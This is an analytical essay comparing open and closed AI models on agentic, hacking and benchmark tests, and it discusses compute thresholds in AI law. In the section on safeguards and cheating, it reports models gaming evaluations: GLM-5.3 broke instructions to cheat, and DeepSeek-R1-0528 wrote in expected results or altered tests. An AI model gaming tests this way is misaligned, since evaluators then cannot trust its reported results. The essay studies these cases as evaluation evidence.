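The gap also depends on how much reliability a user needs. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 92 minutes, three times that of DeepSeek-R1-0528. At an 80% success rate, the horizons were 20 minutes for o3 and just under 4 minutes for R1-0528, a ratio of more than five. If tasks were made up of identical, independent steps, the ratio would be the same at both success rates. The 80% figures are even less certain than the 50% ones, but someone who wants to leave an agent unattended may face a larger gap than the one between the 50% horizons.

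METR has tested very few recent open models. Its log up to May 2026 lists only two open models after those six, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, and none after November 2025. The best closed models are now too capable for METR's current tasks, which it warns can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

### Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months

Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and estimated that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. It found that the horizon of closed models doubled every 5.5 months, so the lag implies

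ratio of task lengths = 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

When the best closed model has a horizon of 12 hours, the best open one should therefore have a horizon of about 7 hours. A model fails half of the tasks at its 50% horizon and many shorter ones, so Mozilla oversimplifies when it concludes that both kinds of model can do tasks under eight hours and neither can do tasks over twelve.

The conversion is sensitive to the doubling time. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a summary of METR's January 2026 update, gives a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, down from 165 days in the previous version. Mozilla cites the new version, but its doubling time of 5.5 months is close to the old figure. With a doubling time of 131 days, a lag of 4.4 months would mean closed models can handle tasks about twice as long as open models can.

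It is also unclear how much data on open models the estimate includes. Louismegatron says that the new version of METR's dataset has no Chinese models. If so, Mozilla based its trend for open models either on very few models or on horizons from the older version. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction. The result agrees with Epoch AI's general estimate of four months but adds little independent support for it.

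More recent results on agentic work disagree. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that its large open model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. By that measure, there is almost no gap. Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. No model reliably met its standards. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis, but open models struggled even with those, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

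Eleven tasks with one attempt each are too few to estimate a lag. Still, the contrast resembles CAISI's result on PortBench, where open models did much worse on unfamiliar programming work than on well-known tests.

### The UK AI Security Institute's comparison

Hacking tests provide the best evidence on long tasks, because government institutes run them on open and closed models under similar conditions. In July 2026, AISI found that two large open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models that were 4 to 7 months older. For open models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

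That range combines two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could solve the easiest tasks, while the hardest are for people with over ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task. The second kind is a long attack on a simulated network, such as the 32-step "The Last Ones", with ten runs per model.

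| | Closed model at the same level, short tasks | Lag | Closed model at the same level, long attack | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | at least 7 months |

Both models were further behind on the long attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best closed model at hacking in its day. The headline range of 4 to 7 months therefore slightly understates how far behind DeepSeek is.

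The difference between short and long tasks matches the arithmetic prediction, but it doesn't prove that reliability is the cause. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI says it can't tell whether models stall because they lack the skill for a particular step or because they can't sustain a long plan. It also treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them than short tasks.

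Lower prices narrow the practical gap. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker could buy more than 40 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Claude run. But as with GPT-5, extra attempts don't help with tasks that a model always fails.

### Kimi K3 and the moving frontier

UK AISI's follow-up on Kimi K3, run jointly with CAISI, also came out in July. It found that an average Kimi K3 run on "The Last Ones" got as far as step 17. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven of ten.

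Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, was the first to complete this attack, in April 2026. Kimi K3 came out in July, so open models were about three months behind if a single success counts. If the criterion is completing the attack most of the time, Kimi K3 had not caught up.

A judge of single answers might see little of this difference, as the step formula shows. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need 93% reliability per step to complete them all in one attempt out of ten, and 99% to do so in seven out of ten. A perfect judge comparing two such models on single steps would prefer the better one about 53 times in 100, a lead of about 21 rating points. But the steps clearly aren't all alike. An agent with 93% reliability per step would complete only 12 steps on average, and Kimi K3 got to 17, so the later steps were probably harder.

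On ExploitBench, the browser-attack test, which gives credit for partial progress, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 didn't reach the most serious outcome, full control over what the target program does, on any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models reached it on an average of 20.

These tests are easier than attacks on well-run companies. "The Last Ones" has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers planted a route through the network. Closed models have since moved on to harder networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, in every completed run, two OpenAI models compromised a network with stronger security and no planted route. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never did. AISI has not yet tested other companies' models on this network, so nobody knows how far behind open models are there.

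### Epoch AI's cyber index

A third estimate comes from Epoch AI. In October 2026, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the leading open model at hacking, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, was level with the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier. Mantell and Stewart give the scores:

| Model | Cyber index |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (closed, March 2026) | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 160 |
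| GPT-5.5 (closed, April 2026) | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed, April 2026) | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 171 |

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to Epoch's general collection and fits all the results with a formula like CAISI's. The fit gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. Epoch then holds those values fixed and estimates each model's ability again, using only its results on the cyber benchmarks. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The method forces the cyber index to rise at the same overall pace as Epoch's general index, so it can't show whether hacking skills are growing faster than other skills. This doesn't affect the estimate of how far open models lag, which depends only on which closed models have similar scores.

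The figure of 6 to 7 months is measured back from October, but GLM-5.3 already existed by 21 August, when Cloutier and colleagues mentioned it. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that its weights would be released two weeks after the announcement. If Z.AI kept to that schedule, the lag was at least a month shorter when the weights came out, which brings it close to AISI's estimate.

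The two estimates also share data. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes an earlier version of the index, which used about 15 benchmarks, including AISI's short tasks and simulated networks. Most measured attack skills, and only one focused on defence. Mantell and Stewart add that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

An average also hides large differences between skills. eWeek reported figures from Z.AI showing that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above the closed model Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8%, but only 54.4% on ExploitBench, where Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially exhausted as a test of leading models, so the similar scores on it are weak evidence of equal ability.

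Anthropic's testers found a smaller gap to an older model, Claude Mythos Preview. In a passage that Willison quotes, they report that GLM-5.3 achieved the hardest outcome in 4% of trials on 100 tasks from an internal benchmark, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never achieved it. The difference between 4% and 6% may be chance, but GLM-5.3's occasional success where GLM-5.2 had none is a real change in what an open model can do.

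GLM-5.3's attacks on the Firefox browser suggest the same thing. Epoch AI ran them in an offline test environment, and the model needed no human help. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI couldn't repeat the result with Chrome.

### Safeguards, cheating and removed data

UK AISI and CAISI rightly measured the American models' ability with safeguards switched off, because refusals would have hidden what the models can do. But ordinary customers get versions with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. For an attacker with an ordinary account, an open model six months behind may already be the most useful one available, so the gap in the help an attacker can get is smaller than the gap in ability.

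Refusals by the open models had little effect on the results. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined one of AISI's short tasks, but AISI says safeguards barely interfered with its tests.

Cheating, by contrast, can inflate scores, because an evaluator who looked only at final scores could count a cheating attempt as a success. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 carried out successful multi-stage attacks in Irregular's tests, but that in a separate evaluation it broke its instructions and cheated to reach correct answers. METR found 15 attempts to cheat in 1,048 runs of DeepSeek-R1-0528, such as writing in the expected results or altering the tests. METR scores such runs as zero, and it also checks closed models' runs.

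Developers can also lower a model's hacking skills on purpose. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing its weights. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside Moonshot could check the company's figures until the weights were public.

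Because of that decision, Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking scores understate what Moonshot could have released. A longer lag in hacking than in coding could reflect such restraint, and another company might choose differently. Removing material is probably harder to reverse than training a model to refuse, because someone would have to teach the model what it is missing. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can still try to do that.

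Distillation may produce a less deliberate form of the same effect. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. Closed models refuse many hacking requests, so a developer who trains on their answers gets few good examples. If that is right, distillation should spread chat skills faster than hacking skills, and a chat leaderboard would be a poor guide to hacking skills even with a perfect judge.

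### Small open models

There are few agentic results for models that run on a gaming card, and even fewer for long tasks. AISI's July comparison and the joint test of Kimi K3 covered only large open models. The smallest recent open models that METR tested have 72 billion parameters, too many for a gaming card.

Most of the evidence is about coding. Qwen3.6-27B came close to Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, but two Gemma 4 models with similar chat ratings had very different coding results. These tasks are usually much shorter than a 20-hour network attack. One reader who uses both Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Opus 4.6 commented on *How far behind are open models?* that Qwen automates a lot of boring work but needs tight supervision.

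The security start-up AISLE has claimed that some small open models can recognise several of the software flaws Anthropic used to show off Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI explains that finding a flaw and building a working attack are separate skills, and that an attacker needs both. In July 2026, the large open model Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed models at building attacks. No comparable test of a small open model has estimated how many months behind it is.

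## What follows for rules triggered by training compute?

Several AI laws use training compute as a trigger because developers can calculate it before there is a model to test for dangerous skills. If models trained with little compute soon match frontier models, this trigger misses some of the models that matter. High chat scores for small open models suggest this is already happening, but those scores are unreliable, so the argument has to be checked against harder tests.

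### How developers count training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. For many language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained its open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the model's training compute was 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, Epoch AI counts only those parameters.

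The formula also shows why small open models rarely reach the thresholds in current laws, the lowest of which is 10^25 FLOP. A model with 31 billion parameters, such as Gemma 4 31B, would need about 54 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold. Google trained Gemma 2 27B, an older model of similar size, on 13 trillion.

### The laws and their thresholds

| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
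|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion rule | 10^26 | Withdrawn in May 2025 |

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so counts as a model with systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as of 27 July 2026). Its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect such models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market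 access*).

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers estimate total training compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to cross the threshold. They can argue that their model is an exception, for example by submitting benchmark results, but the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. Pointing to safeguards isn't enough, because a model with safeguards can still have dangerous capabilities.

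The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's page *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the list of factors, which include the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the model's capabilities and how many businesses and people use it. This power matters for open models because it lets the Commission act on a model's capabilities even if training it took little compute.

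California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. The law's fuller duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold.

One earlier American rule depended on the gap between open and closed models. The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 restricted exports of advanced chips and of the weights of closed models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives its threshold as 10^26 FLOP. The rule didn't restrict open weights, and it exempted closed models weaker than the strongest open one, since guarding a model achieves little if anyone can download a better one. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

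### Hooker's argument against thresholds

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that current thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", mainly because small models increasingly outperform much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, easily beats Falcon 180B, an open model with more than twenty times as many parameters.

Most of the evidence for this trend comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face ran for open models. Over two years, the best daily scores of models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77%, and more and more large models scored below the best small one. The leaderboard used tests with known answers and no AI judge, so Hooker's argument still stands without any judge-based scores.

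It has other weaknesses, though. The questions were public, so developers could train on them. Hooker also compares the best small model of the day with any large model, however old or badly trained.

A model's training compute depends on how much text it was trained on as well as its size. Llama 3 8B has about a ninth as many parameters as Llama 2 70B, but Meta trained it on far more text. Epoch AI estimates that training took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for the smaller model and 8.1 × 10^23 for the larger one, almost the same amount. A small model that beats a large one may therefore have used just as much training compute, in which case it's no evidence against a compute threshold.

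Hooker has other objections that don't depend on any leaderboard. No government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over another number. Researchers can forecast fairly well how a model's error at predicting text falls as training compute grows, but they are much worse at forecasting when a particular skill will appear. A single threshold also treats different kinds of models unequally. For example, a model that covers many languages needs more training to reach the same level in each.

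Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically, so that regulators look at the top 5 to 10% of models each year. Models would be ranked on an index of several risk measures, which could include a ranking by the quality of their open-ended answers, for which Hooker cites Chatbot Arena. Hooker's remedy, not the case against thresholds, could therefore bring chat ratings into the law. This is a real risk because companies have ways to raise their Arena scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which Hooker later co-wrote, is the main critique of those methods.

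### Heim and Koessler's reply

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) respond directly to Hooker and agree that compute is only a crude proxy for risk. More compute usually makes a model better at predicting text, better prediction usually means more capability, and more capability usually means more risk, but these are only loose correlations. They think a threshold should only identify the models that deserve a closer look. Regulators would then use capability tests to decide which safeguards each of those models needs.

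Heim and Koessler compare compute thresholds with American environmental rules, under which a certain concentration of a pollutant triggers a full risk assessment. The first step has to be cheap and hard to manipulate, and they think compute meets both requirements better than capability tests. Cloud companies can check how much computation a customer used without learning how the model works. A developer can make a model fail a test on purpose, but cutting training compute to stay under a threshold generally makes the model worse. A high threshold also spares small companies. At 2024 prices, they estimate that the computing for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26.

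That seems a good defence of using thresholds to find frontier models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* similarly argues that the leading language models have consistently been the ones with the most training compute, so new dangers will probably appear first in those models.

When training compute is used as a first filter, tests can show that a model above the threshold is harmless, and the regulator can then relax the rules. But nobody has to test a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. Heim and Koessler recognise this problem and suggest adding other criteria, such as capabilities or the number of users. The EU can also designate models below the threshold, but the Commission first has to notice them.

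### Does training compute still track ability?

Epoch AI's index of benchmark results makes it possible to check this without chat scores. Epoch AI also lists training compute for some of the models:

| Model | Released | Training compute ÷ EU threshold | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (closed) | March 2023 | 2.1 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (closed) | February 2025 | 3.3 | 142 |
| Grok 4 (closed) | July 2025 | 50 (speculative) | 147 |
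| Qwen3-235B (open) | July 2025 | 0.48 | 146 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 6.6 (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | December 2025 | 0.42 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | January 2026 | 0.58 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 is below the EU compute threshold but scores 22 points higher than the original GPT-4, which is probably above the threshold. That lead is too large to be due to chance. Kimi K2.5 also scores within two points of GPT-5, which used about eleven times as much compute if Epoch's estimate is right. The margins of error are several points wide, so the index can't show which of the two is better.

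The compute figures are less certain than the scores. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 0.8 to 4.4 times the EU threshold, so GPT-4 may have been just below it. Llama 3.1 405B is a firmer example because Meta published its training compute, which was 3.8 times the threshold. That model scored 51% on GPQA-Diamond in Epoch AI's test, while Gemma 4 31B, a small open model from 2026, scores about 85%. Google hasn't published the compute for Gemma 4 31B, but a model of that size would have to be trained on an unusually large amount of text to exceed the threshold.

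Training methods improve every year, so models need less compute to reach the same ability, and regulators can lower the threshold to keep up. These improvements explain Kimi K2.5's lead over the older GPT-4, but not the scores of two models from July 2025. Grok 4 scored less than two points above Qwen3-235B with about 100 times the compute. Even if Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 is ten times too high, Grok 4 still used about ten times as much compute as Qwen3-235B. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored higher than Grok 4 with about an eighth of its compute.

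Those estimates would put Grok 4 above the 10^26 threshold in California and New York law and GPT-5 below it, even though GPT-5 has the higher score.

Models trained with similar compute can also have very different scores. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was trained with 0.49 times the EU compute threshold and scored 141. DeepSeek-V3.2 used slightly less compute and scored almost six points more, compared with an average gap of eight points between the best open and closed models.

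Tuning for benchmarks may explain some of the open models' success, since they do worse on private tests than on public ones. It could make Qwen3-235B look closer to Grok 4 than it is, but it is much less likely to explain a lead of 22 points. So it seems safe to conclude that 10^25 FLOP no longer marks the level of ability it did in 2023, and that training compute is a loose guide to ability even for models released in the same month.

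### What training totals miss

Distillation is probably the largest gap in the EU's method of counting. A developer who trains on answers from a stronger model has to count the compute that produced those answers, unless the data are public, but not the compute that trained the stronger model. Take a made-up teacher, trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, that uses 100 billion parameters per token and writes a trillion tokens of training data. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so:

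- writing the data: 2 × 100 billion × 1 trillion = 0.2 × 10^24
- training a student with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens: 6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion = 2.7 × 10^24
- total that the developer reports: 2.9 × 10^24

The student's training compute is less than a third of the EU threshold, even though some of its ability comes from a model trained with five times the threshold. Epoch AI, however, says in its notes on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Google distilled from Gemini 1.5 Pro, that the smaller model implicitly includes the larger one's compute. New York's legislature tried to address this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The student would have cost about $2 million at Heim and Koessler's prices, so even that rule would not have covered it.

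The written rules leave less of a gap for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever worked. The Commission counts the computation used to update the model and to generate private training data, including attempts the developer discards. It doesn't count the computation used to train separate models that score the attempts.

Heim and Koessler, by contrast, would count only pre-training, the long first stage on general text. In 2024, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to total training compute and, apart from one small robotics model, at most about 14%. They also expected that later training wouldn't let a model catch up with others that had orders of magnitude more pre-training. The near-tie between Qwen3-235B and Grok 4 makes that expectation look doubtful, although better pre-training may partly explain the near-tie.

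Outsiders' estimates can also miss reinforcement learning, because they often start from a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. Kimi K2.5 would cross the EU threshold if Epoch's figure left out training compute equal to 72% of the total. That share would be about five times the 14% that Heim and Koessler reported, but developers have since put much more effort into training models to reason.

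Training compute doesn't include the computation a model does when it is used. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* cites OpenAI's o1 as a challenge to thresholds because it does better when it reasons for longer. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 23 points higher on the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum effort setting than at its low setting, with the same weights and therefore the same training compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training, such as longer reasoning, can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute. At the low end, that would make Kimi K2.5 equivalent to a model trained with about three times the compute of the EU threshold.

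A company that serves a closed model can limit how much reasoning a customer buys, but a user who downloads a model's weights is limited only by their hardware.

The rules also leave a gap when other people modify a model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Kimi K2.5, a third is about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or roughly $1.4 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. Someone who removes a model's safeguards will therefore almost never reach the threshold.

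### Large open models

Even without chat scores, there's good evidence that large open models below the EU threshold can now do what only models above it could do a few years ago. Kimi K2.5's score on Epoch's index shows this. A regulator concerned with a fixed level of ability, such as the skill needed to attack a company network, therefore can't rely on the 10^25 FLOP threshold to find every model that has it.

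The private tests and long hacking tasks both show open models trailing the newest closed ones by several months or more. A new ability will still usually appear first in a closed model, where a compute threshold has a good chance of applying, so special duties for frontier developers can still serve a purpose.

The EU Act makes this distinction harder to apply, because it defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission reads this as a standard that moves with the frontier. An open model that is always a few months behind might never meet it, even if it can do everything that made last year's best model a systemic risk. The Commission could still decide that such a model has an equivalent impact because so many people use it. But the definition is better suited to identifying a dangerous capability when it first appears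 than when it spreads to other models.

The largest open models may soon cross the threshold anyway. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters. If it used 60 billion of them per token (Moonshot's actual figure may differ), it would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 28 trillion training tokens. The gap in the law would then mostly affect older or more efficient open models.

### Small open models

Chat scores have misled people much more about small models. The tuned version of Gemma 2 9B beat GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, but the tuning barely changed what the model knew. On GPQA-Diamond, the untuned model got 32%, compared with 43% for an earlier GPT-4 Turbo and 25% for guessing. Epoch AI estimates that Google trained the original with 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twenty-third of the EU threshold. Anyone who took the AlpacaEval score at face value would wrongly conclude that a frontier model's abilities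 had spread to a model far below any threshold.

By 2026, small models had outscored some older models that were above the threshold, at least on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Qwen3.5 Flash scores 145 on Epoch's index, slightly more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch lists it as a hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3 billion for each token. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, a figure the Commission gives for two other small models, training took about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or a fifteenth of the EU threshold.

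There is no good evidence that small open models carry the same risks as frontier models. Few people have tested the small models on long agentic tasks, nobody has measured how far behind they are at building cyberattacks, and a high chat score can't substitute for either test.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem if some small models turned out to be dangerous. A threshold low enough to include Qwen3.5 Flash would also include Llama 2 70B, which used more compute and scored 25% on GPQA-Diamond, no better than guessing. One of the Commission's examples is a one-billion-parameter language model trained with 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, the same as the estimate for Qwen3.5 Flash. At this level, training compute is almost no help in identifying which models need attention. Testing models directly would work better, perhaps starting with the most widely downloaded small ones.

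### Two ways to get the threshold wrong

Suppose a regulator wants the threshold to track a constant level of ability as training methods improve:

new threshold = old threshold ÷ (yearly gain in efficiency)^(number of years)

If hard tests show that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, the EU's threshold should drop from 10^25 to about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years. If inflated chat scores make the yearly fall look tenfold, the threshold would drop to 10^23 over the same two years, which is the Commission's rough criterion for whether a language model is general-purpose. Nearly every general-purpose language model would then have to meet the duties written for the most dangerous ones.

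This would be expensive for small developers and leave regulators, who may already be short of time, with less of it for the models that matter. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 165 models will be above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. Heim and Koessler add that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall. If society gets better at defending itself, the same ability becomes less dangerous, and the threshold can fall more slowly or even rise.

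Inflated scores can also make rules too lax. Under a rule like the AI Diffusion rule, a stronger open model means fewer controls on closed ones. Llama 4 Maverick debuted in second place on Arena, but the version Meta released ranked 32nd. An official who relied on the earlier ranking would have lifted controls on all but one closed model.

The argument that the EU's threshold is out of date doesn't depend on the chat scores, so their unreliability is no reason to leave the rules unchanged. A regulator who ignores the harder tests will leave capable open models unexamined. That error is harder to undo than setting a threshold too low, because legislators can raise the threshold later but nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded.

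A reasonable compromise is to keep the compute threshold for finding new frontier models and to use checked tests, not chat ratings, to decide which models below it need extra duties. Recital 111 in the Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, supports this by saying that benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risks. Tests of specific dangerous skills come closer to that standard than judge-based leaderboards, which don't meet it. Regulators can also run such tests before developers release a model's weights, as British and American government testers did with Moonshot's Kimi K3.

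## What follows for forecasts of when capabilities spread?

Officials who want to test open models for a dangerous ability, or warn the people it could hurt, need to know roughly when to expect it. The usual forecast is a simple sum:

arrival date = date when the first closed model had the ability + expected lag

If a closed model first shows an ability in March and the expected lag is six months, open models should have it in September. Any error in the lag shifts this forecast by the same amount, so a chat leaderboard that makes open models look five months closer than they are makes the forecast five months too early.

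A forecast also needs a lag measured on a skill similar to the one being forecast. Epoch AI found that open models were about four months behind on its general index in May 2026, but about seven months behind on a test of whether models can follow furniture assembly from photos.

### Why abilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how an ability can spread widely while the leading companies stay ahead. In their model, hardware gets cheaper over time, so a dollar buys more computation, and training methods improve, so the same computation produces better performance. For example, training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

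These improvements make a given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can afford it (the *access effect*). They also increase the performance that a given budget buys, which helps the biggest spenders too (the *performance effect*).

Suppose a large company, a smaller company and an individual each have a fixed budget, and none can yet train a model with Capability X. After one round of improvements, the large company can. After a second round the smaller company can too, and after a third the individual can. By then the large company has a much better model than the other two.

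Pilz and colleagues put no number on the delay, but their model implies one if budgets stay fixed:

lag in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

Epoch AI estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would then be about 15 months behind, and one with a thousandth would be almost four years behind.

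Actual lags are shorter than the formula implies. By Epoch's estimates, the open model Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, which the formula converts to a lag of 16 months. But it came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index after less than six months. Efficiency gains over those months explain a factor of about 2.3, so the remaining factor of almost five must have come from other sources, such as distillation or copying other companies' methods. The compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative, so this calculation is rough.

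Pilz and colleagues also consider cases where the fixed budgets and equal access in their example don't hold. Leading companies have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their best methods secret, which widens the gap. The gap narrows when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leaders had almost nothing left to gain and everyone else could catch up. Many everyday chat requests are probably close to such a ceiling. A chat leaderboard could therefore correctly show that small models have caught up on those requests, but a forecaster would be wrong to expect the same for hacking.

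Someone who could never afford to train a model can download one on the day a company publishes its weights. For most people, then, the date a capability becomes available depends mainly on what large developers decide to release.

### The "no moat" memo

*Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, May 2023) reproduced a leaked memo by a Google researcher, with a note that Patel and Ahmad disagreed with it. The researcher argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open models, which were still slightly worse but were closing the gap "astonishingly quickly". According to the memo, outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. The researcher predicted that open alternatives would eventually eclipse OpenAI unless it changed course.

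The score GPT-4 gave Vicuna was part of the evidence. The memo's timeline says Vicuna had "parity" with Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, but it also calls the evaluation method "suspect".

The memo also cited human preferences. In one comparison, people preferred the small open model Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time. In another, the open model Open Assistant won 48.3% of comparisons with ChatGPT, which converts to a deficit of only 12 rating points. People comparing chat answers had also failed to see how much the small models lacked, so the researcher would probably have reached the same conclusion without an AI judge.

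Later tests show how large the gap was. In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 70B, which was more than five times the size of Vicuna. Cloutier and colleagues compared it with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a version of the model behind ChatGPT, on four tests from that period. With the period's best result on each test set to 100, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7 and Llama 2 70B averaged 39.9. They credit Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 86 in July 2024, as the first open model to close that gap.

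ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Vicuna's judged score therefore suggested that open models had nearly caught up after four months, while the lag on the tests was up to 20 months. The true lag may be somewhat shorter, because 86 is well above 75.7 and an open model that Cloutier and colleagues didn't test could have passed GPT-3.5 Turbo earlier.

The memo was right that cheap fine-tuning would spread, and Google later took its advice to publish small models. But it was wrong to expect large models to lose their advantage. The leading open model of December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has about 230 times as many parameters as Vicuna. The memo also said that people wouldn't pay for a restricted model if a free one was comparable. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualized revenue since May 2025, so customers evidently didn't find the free models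 comparable. The memo's prediction that open models would "eventually" eclipse OpenAI can't be refuted because it has no date.

### A forecast for 3 December 2026

In June 2026, Jamie Dborin plotted the lag of the best open models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since summer 2024, and Dborin's forecast used a straight line through the data, which reached zero around 3 December 2026.

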